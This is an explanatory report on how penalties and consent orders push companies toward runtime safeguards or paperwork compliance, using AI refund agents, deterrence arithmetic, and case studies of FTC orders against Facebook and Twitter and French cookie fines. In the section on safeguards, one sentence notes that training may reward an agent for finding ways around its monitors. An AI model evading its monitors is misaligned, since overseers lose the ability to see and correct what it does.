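# How penalties on companies that deploy AI agents may change safety practice at AI labs

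## How a penalty after the fact can change a product's design

If a company deploys an AI system that causes harm, a regulator or court may impose an ex post penalty, which is a sanction that follows harm or a violation. A licence or safety test, by contrast, is a condition that a company must meet before release. Most industries have long faced ex post penalties, but they are new for AI systems that act on their own, and it is unclear how companies will respond. A punished company, or the laboratory that supplied its AI model, might build controls that restrain the system while it is running. It might instead write policies, pay for an audit and leave the product much as it was.

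### Agents, deployers and labs

An online shop might let an AI system handle refunds. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the system reads the message, looks up the order, decides that the claim is valid and sends the money back without any employee seeing the claim. This system is an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or using websites, to carry out a task with little step-by-step direction. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) lists three features that distinguish agents from ordinary chatbots: they choose how to reach a goal set by the user, can use software tools and other AI systems, and act directly on the outside world, for instance by making a payment. Because the shop chose only the goal, it cannot fully predict the steps the agent will take.

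The shop is the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work, whether or not it built the underlying model. The EU's AI Act uses the word in roughly this way, but Reed and colleagues use it only for intermediate firms that adapt a general model to a particular trade. The model probably came from a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable general AI models.

The lab and the deployer can be the same company. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, sell access to their models and also run their own agents. A lab penalized as a deployer can retrain the model itself. A shop that deploys a lab's model can cap refunds and keep logs, but it knows little about how the model works. A penalty on the shop affects the lab only through pass-through, the share of the penalty that ends up as a cost or demand on the lab. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) formally models this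 supply-chain problem.

### What an authority can order

An enforcement action is a step that a public authority takes against a particular firm. The best-known kind is the fine, which does not itself require the firm to change its product. The firm pays, then decides whether a redesign would cost less than the risk of another fine.

A consent order reaches further into how a company is run. It is a binding settlement in which the company accepts duties, usually without admitting fault. The duties can be technical (delete this data, restrict that access) or organisational (appoint a responsible officer, run a risk programme), and an outside assessor often reports on whether the company is meeting them. In *Law, Public Enforcement of*, a survey of the theory, the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell (2008) point out that settlements weaken deterrence, since a company that prefers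 to settle must expect to suffer less by settling. The authority may be able to offset this with tougher sanctions.

An injunction is a court order requiring a firm to do something or to stop doing it. For the shop, that might mean no automatic refunds above a certain sum, a limit an engineer would have to write into the code. A suspension takes the product out of service, commonly until the company has met some condition. Polinsky and Shavell treat the loss of the right to operate in a market as incapacitation, which works even on a firm that no fine would deter, because a firm cannot do harm with a product it cannot run. A recall is a formal duty to fix a product already sold or in use. For software, the fix may be a remote update, which can change every copy within days. However, the company usually writes the update itself, and the authority has to judge whether it is good enough.

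Authorities can also choose whether to penalise a dangerous act or only the harm it causes. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of storing chemicals in a substandard tank, where the state can penalise the owner for using the tank or wait until it leaks. The penalty for using the tank can be smaller because most substandard tanks never leak, which helps when a firm could not afford to pay for a whole disaster. Similarly, authorities could penalise a shop for running a refund agent without limits, or wait until the agent loses money. Penalising the shop before any loss works only if inspectors can tell whether an agent's limits are adequate.

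### Safeguards that run and safeguards on paper

A runtime safeguard is a control that acts while a system operates, such as monitoring, access limits, blocking or automatic shutdown. For the refund agent, it could be a payment system that rejects any refund above $100, or a monitor that halts the agent after ten refunds in a minute. Paperwork compliance means policies, assessments and certificates that satisfy an authority without changing what the product does. The shop might adopt a refund policy, commission a risk assessment and name a manager as responsible for AI, while the agent keeps paying out as before. These documents can still be useful. The shop may learn from a risk assessment that it needs the $100 limit, but the assessment is only paperwork if nobody sets that limit.

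A rough formula shows why the distinction matters so much for agents. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) express the expected harm of an autonomous action as the product of four factors: the probability of failure, the value exposed, the agent's authority to act without a human, and propagation, which is the number of further steps before somebody catches the failure. The formula is a conceptual model that they have not calibrated. They argue that a company can reduce the harm without changing the probability of failure, by narrowing the agent's authority or adding places where someone can see what it is doing. A policy document changes none of the four factors until somebody acts on it. Suppose the refund agent goes wrong once in a thousand cases. If it can pay out $5,000 at a time, errors cost the shop up to $5 per case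 on average. A $100 limit reduces that maximum to 10 cents with the same error rate.

There are still reasons to expect companies to respond with paperwork. Reed and colleagues observe that a regulator can verify whether a company did its testing and filed its documents without judging the quality of either, so compliance with detailed process rules tends to become box-ticking. They think agents make this worse, because oversight requires some insight into why a system acts and agents give little, so governance may become a "performative exercise". Monitoring also has a drawback for the company, because good logs can be used as evidence against it. A firm that watches its agent closely cannot later claim that it did not know. Reed and colleagues think that policies for reviewing an agent's decisions cannot be enough, and that the company has to restrict by technical means what the agent can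 do.

Three questions help to tell which of the two a penalty has produced, whether the product is a social network, a car or an AI agent.

1. Did the product's behaviour change? The evidence has to concern what the product does in use. A new committee or a bigger compliance budget does not count, though either may lead to a change later.
2. Who checked? The company's own word is the weakest answer. An assessor is better, with the reservation that the company usually pays the assessor and that assessors may read documents where they ought to test products. A regulator or an independent researcher who tried the product is better still.
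3. Did the change last? Companies replace software constantly, and a limit that survives the month of the settlement may disappear in the next redesign. Agents add a difficulty of their own, which Reed and colleagues, borrowing a term from other researchers, describe as runtime behavioural drift: an agent's conduct shifts as its interactions accumulate, even if nobody edits it. Training may also reward an agent for finding ways around its monitors.

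### The arithmetic of deterrence

The standard economic explanation of why a company would build the safeguard goes back to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, and Gary Becker gave it its modern form. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974), reprinted from a 1968 article, Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Becker meant the analysis to cover white-collar violations as well as robbery and murder, and it suits companies rather well because they do weigh costs and benefits.

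The central quantity is the expected penalty, which is the probability of being punished multiplied by the size of the punishment. To somebody who is indifferent to risk, a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine is equivalent to a certain $100 fine. Polinsky and Shavell use this to derive the ideal fine. If a violation does harm *h* and the authority punishes it with probability *p*, the fine should be *h*/*p*, because the expected penalty is then *p* × *h*/*p* = *h*, the full amount of the harm. An authority that punishes one violation in twenty therefore has to set the fine at twenty times the harm.

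Doubling the fine deters a risk-neutral offender exactly as much as doubling the probability of punishment. Raising a fine costs the state almost nothing, whereas raising the probability means hiring investigators, so there is an economic case for very large fines. The case is weaker if offenders like risk, because Becker showed that such offenders respond more to the probability than to the size of the fine, which is also what judges of the time tended to believe.

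Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, carry the same reasoning over to AI agents. Their firm decides how many agents to deploy and how much to spend on verification, *B*. For a given number of agents, it chooses *B* so as to minimise

C(*B*) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − *s*(*B*))*L*

Here C(*B*) is the cost of verifying, *L* the amount of work the agents do, *s*(*B*) the share of it that the firm can verify, τ how closely the agents follow human intent, and ℓ what unverified failures cost the firm through fines, lawsuits, insurance or lost reputation. Spending on verification rises with ℓ and with the number of agents, falls as the agents become better aligned, and drops to the feasible minimum as ℓ approaches zero. These results support the case for penalties, but the model assumes that the firm can reduce its exposure only by verifying more or deploying fewer agents. It cannot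 change ℓ, whereas a real firm can also try to make the penalty itself smaller.

### A firm that buys only the paperwork

A hypothetical example shows what can happen when a firm can persuade the authority to reduce its fine. The firm runs an agent that breaks a rule. There is a 5% chance that the authority punishes the violation, and the fine is $50 million, so the expected penalty is $2.5 million. The firm can buy a runtime safeguard for $20 million, which lowers that chance to 1%. It can also spend $1 million on documents that don't change the agent but persuade the authority to cut any fine by 60%. The table adds the firm's spending to the resulting expected penalty.

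| What the firm buys | Total cost with a $50m fine | Total cost with a $1bn fine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.5m | $50m |
| Safeguard only | $20.5m | $30m |
| Paperwork only | $2m | $21m |
| Both | $21.2m | $25m |

With the $50 million fine, the safeguard costs $20 million and reduces expected penalties by $2 million. The documents cost $1 million and reduce them by $1.5 million, so the firm buys only the documents.

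Raising the fine twentyfold, to $1 billion, would still not lead the firm to add the safeguard. If the violation does $50 million of harm, $1 billion is the fine that the *h*/*p* formula gives. Without the documents, the safeguard would be worth buying, because it costs $20 million and cuts the expected penalty from $50 million to $10 million. But the documents are a cheaper option, and they reduce the effective fine to $400 million. Lowering the probability of a penalty by four percentage points then saves the firm only $16 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. The public loses too if the safeguard works by preventing four violations in five, because it would have averted $40 million of harm for $20 million.

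The safeguard is worth its price to the firm when the drop in probability, times the fine, times the share of the fine left after the credit, exceeds that price. Without any credit for documents, the fine in this example must exceed $500 million. With a 60% credit the threshold is $1.25 billion, and with a 90% credit it is $5 billion. If the firm can escape the whole fine by producing documents, no fine is large enough to make the safeguard worth buying. Polinsky and Shavell note that safety regulations often set a standard of care that frees a company from liability once the company meets it. Where that standard consists of documents, a company can escape liability by producing them.

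Credit for documents can therefore cancel the effect of a larger fine. But if the authority gave the 60% reduction only to firms that had both the documents and the working safeguard, the firm facing a $1 billion fine would buy both, because its total cost would be $25 million, compared with $50 million if it did nothing. The threshold would fall to about $460 million, lower than with no credit.

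The 60% has a real counterpart in American criminal law. A judge who fines a company calculates a culpability score, which sets the range of multipliers applied to a base fine. In the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), a score of 5 means a multiplier between 1.00 and 2.00, and a score of 2 means one between 0.40 and 0.80, which is 60% lower. Under the rule as the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2013) set it out, the judge subtracts three points if the company had an effective compliance and ethics programme at the time of the offence. The company loses this reduction if it unreasonably delays reporting the offence. The same three points have a smaller proportional effect for worse offenders, since going from 10 to 7 cuts the range by 30%. The table covers only criminal fines and doesn't show how often judges grant the reduction. Other authorities use discretion to similar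 effect. Reed and colleagues quote the policy of Britain's data protection regulator, under which firms that report themselves and can show strong accountability arrangements may expect the regulator to take this into account.

Officials know that empty programmes could earn the discount, and the word "effective" is there to prevent this. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) has prosecutors ask whether a programme is well designed, whether it has adequate resources and powers, and whether it works in practice. A summary of an earlier version on the legal news site JD Supra repeats the department's warning against "paper programs". The mistake in the example above can still happen because prosecutors cannot always tell whether a programme works in practice. For an AI agent, someone has to test the agent, or at least read its logs with some understanding,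 to find out. An authority without people who can do this will probably rely on the documents.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example leaves out damage to reputation, which can cost a company far more than any fine. Darapaneni and colleagues cite the roughly $100 billion that Facebook lost in market value in the two weeks after the Cambridge Analytica disclosures of March 2018, which revealed the misuse of its users' data. A company that fears a loss on this scale has a reason to build the safeguard regardless of the fine. It is hard to say how strong that reason is, because share prices can recover, and customers who cannot inspect an agent may be as satisfied with a certificate as a regulator is.

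The example also treats the firm as a single decision-maker, though managers make the decisions and shareholders pay the fines. Polinsky and Shavell argue that a firm facing the right expected fine will give its staff suitable incentives, but that this fails when an employee can cause more harm than he or she could ever pay for, and that the threat of prison may then be worthwhile. Britain's financial regulator already holds named senior managers personally responsible for certain failures. Such liability could push managers toward the safeguard itself or toward paperwork showing that they took care, since either could protect their careers.

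Deterrence depends on how likely the firm thinks a penalty is, and nobody has measured this for AI agents. The usual substitute is a base rate, a starting probability taken from a reference class of similar past cases. A safeguard can also produce evidence against the firm. If its logs double the chance that the authority proves the remaining violations, the probability of a penalty falls from 5% to 2% instead of 1%, and with the $1 billion fine the saving shrinks from $40 million to $30 million before any credit for documents. Deployers are also often smaller than the labs that supply them, and a $1.25 billion threshold means little to a firm that would be bankrupt at a tenth of that.

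Of the factors the example omits, learning most strengthens the case for penalties. The firm in the example knows from the start what the safeguard is, what it costs and how well it works. Real engineers often find out what to build from an accident and the investigation that follows, so an enforcement action may change a design even when the fine is too small to matter. Rivals can read the findings too. Reed and colleagues doubt that much can be learned this way from agents' breaches. They argue that a regulator can identify a single breach, but because an agent decides afresh each time, the breach gives little insight into whether that agent or a similar one will do the same again.

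## Facebook and Twitter under FTC consent orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, has long used consent orders against technology companies. Twitter came under one in 2011 and Facebook in 2012, and both later paid penalties for allegedly breaking them. Enough time has passed to check whether the orders changed what the products did. The FTC sent demands to AI labs in 2026, and a settlement with a lab would probably take the same form.

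### From complaint to penalty

No federal agency in the US has explicit authority to set basic security standards for consumer data. The FTC fills the gap with a 1914 law against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. *“Reasonable” Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases* (Wright and Hamin, 2024), a review for the Atlantic Council think tank, explains how the agency applies this law to data. A company deceives its users if it promises good security in its privacy policy but doesn't provide it. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause people substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid, and no benefit to consumers or competition outweighs the injury.

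A case starts when the commissioners have reason to believe that a company has broken this law. They issue a complaint, which is a set of allegations, and the company either contests it or settles. Almost all companies settle, and the duties in the resulting consent order usually last 20 years.

A typical order first forbids the conduct described in the complaint. It then requires a "comprehensive program" for privacy or security. The company must put someone in charge of the program, identify risks, design safeguards, and test and revise them. An assessor reports on the program once near the start and then every two years. The company must also keep records and answer the FTC's questions.

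Gray (2018) notes in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* that companies almost never pay in a first privacy case unless consumers lost money directly. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the FTC's main way to get money for consumers after a first violation. Wright and Hamin think this may leave companies with less reason to invest in security before something goes wrong.

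A company that breaks its order can face civil penalties. The Department of Justice normally brings the case and has to show that a violation more likely than not occurred, but it does not have to show that anyone was harmed. In 2018 the maximum penalty was $41,484 per violation, and each day of a continuing failure could count as a separate violation. For a platform with 100 million users, one violation per user would come to more than $4 trillion. No court would impose that, and Gray warns against assuming that the prospect of huge penalties is a strong deterrent.

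The expected penalty for a first violation is therefore close to zero, no matter how likely the FTC is to discover it. The next violation is expensive only because of the order. How well the order deters that violation depends on whether it forbids anything specific and whether anyone would notice a breach.

### What the assessors checked

FTC officials expected a lot from the assessments when they settled with Google in 2011 and Facebook in 2012. David Vladeck, then head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, said auditors would make sure companies "bake privacy in at every step". A colleague, Jim Kohm, predicted that one audit might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

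Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, read the public versions of the reports and found them "woefully inadequate". This was partly due to the wording of the orders, which required a programme "reasonably designed" to "address" privacy risks, a weaker duty than protecting privacy. Google's assessor examined seven points, including whether Google had a written programme, employees who worked on it and a process for assessing risks. To confirm them, the assessor noted that Google had a published privacy policy, trained some of its staff and gave managers a form to fill in when a privacy issue arose. The public version of the 2012 report was 22 pages long, although Google's products ranged from email and video to self-driving cars.

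The companies had also chosen an undemanding method, attestation, in which managers assert that their controls work and the assessor reports on whether the assertion is correct. The managers also select the criteria, which one security expert quoted by Gray compares to a high jumper setting the height of the bar. Another expert explains that an assessor checks whether the company has a strong password policy, whereas an auditor tries to set up an account with a weak password. An auditor testing the refund agent in the previous section would ask it for a refund that it ought to refuse, where an assessor would read the refund policy.

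Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, made a similar criticism in 2016 after studying reports on Google and the device maker TRENDnet. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC’s Privacy Assessments*, the assessments test whether managers' claims are true, yet many people in policy mistake them for formal audits. Hoofnagle thought agencies relied on assessments because they generally lacked the authority and political will to impose the fines of nine figures or more needed to change dominant platforms.

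An assessment that starts from what managers say is badly suited to privacy, because most of the FTC's cases concern things the company overlooked or failed to explain to users. Gray gives the example of Google's first report. The FTC alleged that Google misled users of Apple's Safari browser during the period the report covered, but the public version does not mention the matter.

A favourable report could still help a company in trouble. When the FTC accused the identity protection firm LifeLock of breaking its order, commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen argued in a 2015 dissent that the agency should not fault data security that an outside assessor had approved. If her view had become the rule, a favourable report would have earned companies full credit for documents, as described in the previous section.

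Some regulators were already asking for more. Gray notes that the Irish data protection authority required 45 detailed changes when it reviewed Facebook in 2011 and 2012.

### Facebook's favourable reports and the $5 billion penalty

Facebook's 2012 order barred it from misrepresenting how far it shared personal information and required a privacy programme with assessments every two years. The FTC (2019) alleged that the company began breaking the order within months. When the order became final in August 2012, Facebook's main privacy page had a notice that apps could receive users' data through their friends. Four months later Facebook removed the notice but continued the sharing. Apps could still receive data about users who chose the most restrictive privacy settings, unless those users found a separate page for apps and opted out there.

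Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would stop giving developers data about their users' friends. According to the FTC, it separately told developers with existing apps that they could keep collecting the data for another year, and some access continued until at least June 2018. The agency also alleged that Facebook generally did not screen developers before giving them data, and that its response to misuse often depended on whether it profited from the developer.

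The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained information about as many as 87 million people through an app that collected data on its users' friends. Most of those people had never used the app. The accounting firm PwC, then Facebook's assessor, wrote in a 2017 report that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". The campaign group EPIC (2018) obtained a redacted copy of the report, and The Star (2018) reported that the assessment covered the period in which Cambridge Analytica gained access. PwC may well have been right about the controls it checked. The app had collected the data through a feature that Facebook offered to developers, so perhaps no control had failed.

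In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, almost 20 times the largest earlier privacy penalty anywhere. The penalty was 9% of its 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion. Facebook's shares rose by about 2% on 12 July, when news of the deal leaked. Facebook had already told investors in April that it expected to pay between $3 billion and $5 billion, but the rise still suggests that they did not expect the new restrictions to damage the business. Darapaneni and colleagues estimate that Facebook lost roughly $100 billion in market value after the Cambridge Analytica disclosures, 20 times the penalty.

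The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. Rohit Chopra, who voted against it, objected that it did not change the advertising business that gave Facebook its reason to collect so much data. Most of the settlement's terms deal with who makes decisions about privacy. Facebook had to create an independent privacy committee on its board and appoint compliance officers whom only that committee could remove. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must certify compliance every quarter and personally faces civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. The company must also review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and document its decisions.

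The FTC also changed the assessor's job. Under the new order, the assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests, and not rely primarily on what managers assert. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor. Gray had criticized the old assessments on much the same grounds the year before.

A few clauses concern the product itself, and these are the closest the order comes to requiring runtime safeguards. Facebook may not target ads using phone numbers that people gave for security, and may not ask new users for the passwords to their email accounts. It must encrypt passwords, scan its systems for any stored in readable form, and get consent before using facial recognition in ways that go beyond what it has told users. It must also cut off app developers who will not certify that they follow its rules or cannot justify their need for data.

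### What Facebook's engineers built and removed

The most visible removal was facial recognition. In November 2021 the company, by then renamed Meta, announced that it would shut down the system that recognised people in photographs and delete the face templates of more than a billion users. This went further than the FTC's order, which required only consent for new uses. Meta had also recently settled a class action under an Illinois law on biometric data for $650 million, so the order explains only part of the decision.

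Developers' access to friends' data also ended, but the Cambridge Analytica scandal and the investigation that followed seem a more likely cause than the $5 billion fine. According to the FTC, the sharing may have stopped as early as June 2018, three months after the story broke and a year before the settlement.

New controls took longer. In April 2022 the news site Motherboard published a leaked document that engineers on Meta's advertising systems had written the year before. They warned that they lacked adequate control over how their systems used data, so they could not confidently promise not to use a given kind of data for a given purpose. By then a comprehensive privacy programme had been compulsory for nine years. Gray had noticed the same gap in the public assessments, which gave no sign that companies mapped where personal data went.

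In August 2024 Meta's engineers described Policy Zones, a runtime safeguard that attaches permitted purposes to data and blocks forbidden uses while code is running. Meta may have built it because the order requires the company to review every product, but European privacy law, which limits the purposes for which companies may use data, could also be a reason. The description is Meta's own, and outsiders cannot easily test how much of the company's data the system covers.

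Meta said in early 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019. If that figure is roughly right, complying with the settlement has cost Meta more than the fine did, though the spending does not prove that its products changed.

Some of the changes may not last. Meta began testing facial recognition again in October 2024, this time to catch fraudulent advertisements that use celebrities' faces. In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to let AI carry out up to 90% of its product risk reviews. Meta replied that people would still handle new and complicated issues. Under such a plan, the company could still document a review of every product while people reviewed far fewer of them.

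### The 2023 allegations and where they stand

In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had broken its orders again. Facebook had told parents that children using its Messenger Kids app could talk only to contacts their parents had approved, but coding errors had let some children join group chats and calls with unapproved contacts. The agency also alleged that Facebook had promised to cut off apps that a user had not opened for 90 days, but let some of them keep receiving data until mid-2020. Most of this conduct came before the new order took effect in April 2020, so it is better evidence of how weak the 2012 order was than of how well its replacement works.

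The FTC also said that the new assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy programme, whereas PwC had given the old programme a favourable report in 2017. We can't tell from one case whether the stricter rules or the change of firm led to the different findings, but an assessor who must test a programme can at least find faults in it.

The FTC proposed to ban Meta from making money from young users' data and to limit its use of facial recognition, according to The Record's *Meta loses court bid seeking to stop FTC from reopening privacy order*. Meta sued in November 2023 to stop the proceeding. In March 2024 a federal judge refused to pause it and called Meta's claim of irreparable harm "exceedingly weak" (Insurance Journal, 2024). At a hearing before the commissioners in November 2024, Meta's lawyer said the company "vigorously" disputed the factual allegations, but most of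 the argument was about whether the agency had the power to change the order (FTC, 2024, transcript). The commissioners concluded in the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025) that the agency had this power.

An appeals court has since overturned a ruling that had dismissed Meta's challenge. MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the government was opposing a renewed motion to stop the FTC. By November, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*, Meta was arguing that only the federal court, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over the settlement. Three and a half years after the FTC made its allegations, there is still no ruling on whether they are true.

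In September 2026 a New Mexico state jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times. The subjects included data privacy, hate speech, misinformation and the investigation of app developers that Facebook commissioned after Cambridge Analytica, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. In October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, as Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reported. The jury ruled on the claims against Meta, whereas Facebook settled the FTC's complaints in 2012 and 2019 before any court could rule on them. However, the jury's findings concern what Meta told the public and do not show which controls were running inside its products.

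Facebook's product changed, but the changes outsiders can confirm are mainly removals, and the best-documented one came before the fine. The evidence for the most substantial new control comes from the company's own description.

### Twitter's two orders

Twitter's first order, in 2011, came after intruders twice gained administrative control of the service in 2009. The FTC alleged that Twitter had given almost all its employees that level of control. The order required a security programme and an outside assessment every two years for ten years.

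In July 2020, nine years into Twitter's order, a Florida teenager and several accomplices phoned Twitter employees, tricked them into giving up their login details and reached the company's internal tools. A few stolen logins were again enough to take over prominent accounts, and the group posted requests for Bitcoin from those of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Elon Musk and others. The teenager later pleaded guilty.

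Twitter hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, as head of security after this attack and dismissed him in January 2022. In disclosures to federal agencies that became public that August, Zatko alleged that Twitter had never complied with the 2011 order. He also alleged that about half of its 500,000 servers ran outdated software and that thousands of employees had wide access to the live system. Twitter called his account a false narrative, and no court has tested it. Zatko told a Senate committee that the FTC was out of its depth and let companies assess their own compliance. Hoofnagle and Gray had reached a similar conclusion from the reports.

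The FTC's own case against Twitter was about advertising. From 2013 to 2019 the company asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts. Daily Security Review's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on X Corp Bid to Void Twitter Settlement* (2026) describes how it then used them to target advertisements without saying so. Twitter paid $150 million in May 2022 and accepted a new 20-year order. The penalty was about 3% of its 2021 revenue, compared with 9% for Facebook. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Markey, senators say the FTC "found" a violation of the 2011 order, but Twitter settled, so this too legally remained an allegation.

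Twitter had stopped using security phone numbers for advertising long before it paid its penalty. It told users about the problem in October 2019 and said it had fixed it by 17 September, two months after the FTC accused Facebook of the same practice. The dates are consistent with Twitter having learned from Facebook's case, though it may have found the problem by chance. If it did learn from the case, Facebook's penalty changed Twitter's product more than Twitter's own FTC order had.

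Anyone with a Twitter account can check whether the company meets at least one duty in the 2022 order, which is to offer a second login step that does not require a phone number, such as an authentication app or a security key. Under the 2011 order, outsiders had no practical way to see whether the security programme was working.

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. Within two weeks the heads of privacy, security and compliance had resigned. In a February 2024 letter to Congress, the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, wrote that Musk had told staff to give outside writers full access to the company's systems. Long-serving security employees worried that this would violate the order, so they had Twitter staff look things up for the writers instead. This is the best evidence that an order can keep a safeguard in place, because it gave employees a reason to resist the owner. But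 the protection depended on employees who knew the order, and the company had just lost many of them.

On 15 May 2026, X asked the FTC to set aside or modify the 2022 order (Budington, *X's FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected*, 2026). X argued, among other things, that everyone responsible for the original failures has left and that it now has a "world-class" programme (National Law Review, *FTC Seeks Comment on X Corp. Petition*, 2026). As a fallback, X wants the order to end in 2026 instead of 2042. X also argued that lifting or changing the order is critical to American leadership in artificial intelligence (FTC, 2026). X had merged with Musk's AI lab, xAI, in 2025.

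Twelve states led by Iowa support the petition, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026), and privacy groups oppose it. The California Business & Consumer Services Agency (2026) argued that granting it would look like another politically motivated pardon. Villafranco's *Rethinking FTC Order Duration* (2026) summarises a less partisan case for change from the law firm Kelley Drye, which objects to 20 years as a default length for orders that the FTC has not seriously reconsidered for decades. Comments closed on 2 July, and the commission does not appear to have decided by early December.

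There is little sign that Twitter's security improved under the 2011 order. A hacker and a dismissed executive, rather than the assessor, provided the public checks on it. The 2022 order worked better in the episode with the outside writers. If the commission grants the petition, that order will have lasted less than five years.

### LabMD and the more specific orders

The FTC did answer its critics, but it made its largest change only after losing a court case. In 2005 an employee of the medical testing company LabMD installed a file-sharing program at work and unintentionally exposed a file on 9,300 patients. Another company, Tiversa, found the file in 2008 and asked LabMD to pay for fixing the weakness. When LabMD refused, Tiversa went to the FTC. The agency issued a complaint in 2013 and proposed its usual order, which required a comprehensive security programme.

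Nearly every other company had settled, but LabMD fought its case. An administrative judge dismissed the complaint because the FTC had not shown that the exposure injured anyone or was likely to, and the commissioners reversed that decision in 2016. In 2018 a federal appeals court struck down the FTC's order for a different reason. According to Wright and Hamin, the court objected that the order did not require LabMD to stop any specific act. Instead, it required the company to overhaul its security to meet a standard of reasonableness too indefinite for a court to enforce. The same vagueness troubled Gray, but the court considered it from the company's side.

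The FTC then rewrote its template for consent orders. PubKGroup's *FTC Points to Three Key Changes* reports that Andrew Smith, the head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, reviewed the new orders in January 2020. He said they were more specific, required assessors to identify the evidence for their conclusions, and required security reports to go to the company's board or top management every year.

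Wright and Hamin traced the change through 47 cases between 2002 and 2024, all about weaknesses that outsiders had exploited or could exploit. They read each order and used software to group orders with similar wording. For most of the period the text hardly changed. Later orders for very different companies repeated language from the FTC's 2002 settlement with Microsoft, with a few added duties. From 2007, for instance, companies had to oversee their service providers. In 2013 and 2014 the FTC began to require makers of devices and apps to consider security when designing and testing their software.

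The 14 orders that came after LabMD are much more detailed. The table shows the practices that Wright and Hamin found most often.

| Practice required | Orders, out of 14 | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration testing, in which testers try to break in | 12 | At intervals |
| Limits on who can reach data | 8 | While the system runs |
| Logging and monitoring of access to sensitive data | 7 | While the system runs |
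| Multifactor authentication | 6 | While the system runs |
| Code review | 3 | Usually before release |

Some duties addressed the specific failure in the complaint. The router maker D-Link had to provide automatic updates, and Zoom had to limit the rate of login attempts. An inspector can check either requirement without deciding what "reasonable" means.

Even so, the most common item in the table is a periodic test, and barely half of the orders require limits on access. The newer orders also require more paperwork than the old ones, since companies must document their plans, practices and risks at least once a year. They keep the general duty to identify risks and design safeguards. Wright and Hamin see good reason for this, because a fixed list of controls written today would be out of date long before a 20-year order ended. Their review covers what the orders require but not whether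 the companies complied, and the FTC's privacy division has only a few dozen people to check compliance.

The FTC has since issued similar orders covering AI products, including Rite Aid's facial recognition and the writing tool Rytr. An order for an AI agent could follow Zoom's and specify a limit, such as a cap on payments or on actions per minute. It could also require a comprehensive programme, as Microsoft's did. The FTC's staff could test the cap themselves, but they would probably learn about the programme from an assessor.

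State authorities have gone furthest in specifying what a product must do. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to nearly every state and territory over claims that it had hidden evidence of its apps being addictive. Smalley (2026) reports in *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections* that users under 18 will get at most two hours a day on the apps, will have no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and will not see "likes" on their posts. An investigator could check these restrictions by opening an account as a 15-year-old. But the restrictions only work if Meta knows how old its users are, and the states had also accused it of relying on whatever age a child typed in.

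## French fines over cookie consent buttons

On 31 December 2021, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because their websites made it harder to refuse tracking than to accept it. Anyone with a web browser could see the violation. The CNIL gave both companies three months to fix it, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, and both added a button for refusing. The CNIL's later cases show that a site can have such a button and still track people who press it.

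### Five clicks against one

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies keep a login or shopping basket working, while others record what people look at so that companies can target advertisements. French law, which follows an EU directive, requires consent for the advertising kind. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required that people give this consent freely, and in 2019 the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, published its conclusion that refusing must be as easy as accepting. In September 2020 it recommended that sites put both choices on the same screen, and it gave companies until 1 April 2021 to adapt. Research cited by the CNIL and repeated in JURIST's *France watchdog fines Google, Facebook €210M for cookie usage* (2022) found that 93% of users never go past the first screen, which makes that screen the most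 important one.

The CNIL had already fined Google €100 million in December 2020, partly for placing cookies without consent. In February 2021 a senior official told Google to put an "I refuse" button next to "I accept", but Google left it out. The CNIL's *Deliberation of the restricted committee No. SAN-2021-023 of 31 December 2021* (2021) reports that when inspectors visited google.fr and youtube.com on 1 June, they could accept all cookies with one click but needed at least five to refuse them: one to open a settings page, three to switch off separate settings and one to confirm.

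The CNIL fined Google seven months after the inspection. The case moved quickly partly because inspectors needed little help from Google. When the company refused to say how many people in France visited the two sites, the CNIL used published audience figures of 51 million a month for Google and 46 million for YouTube. The cookie rules also come from the ePrivacy Directive rather than the GDPR, under which Ireland's regulator would have led the investigation.

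Google had a financial reason to keep the old banner. The CNIL cited an industry survey in which the share of desktop users accepting cookies fell from 70% to 55% in the spring of 2021, once sites had to ask explicitly. It also estimated that France contributed €580 million to €640 million a year to the profit of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which is about four times the fine.

### The penalty for each day of delay

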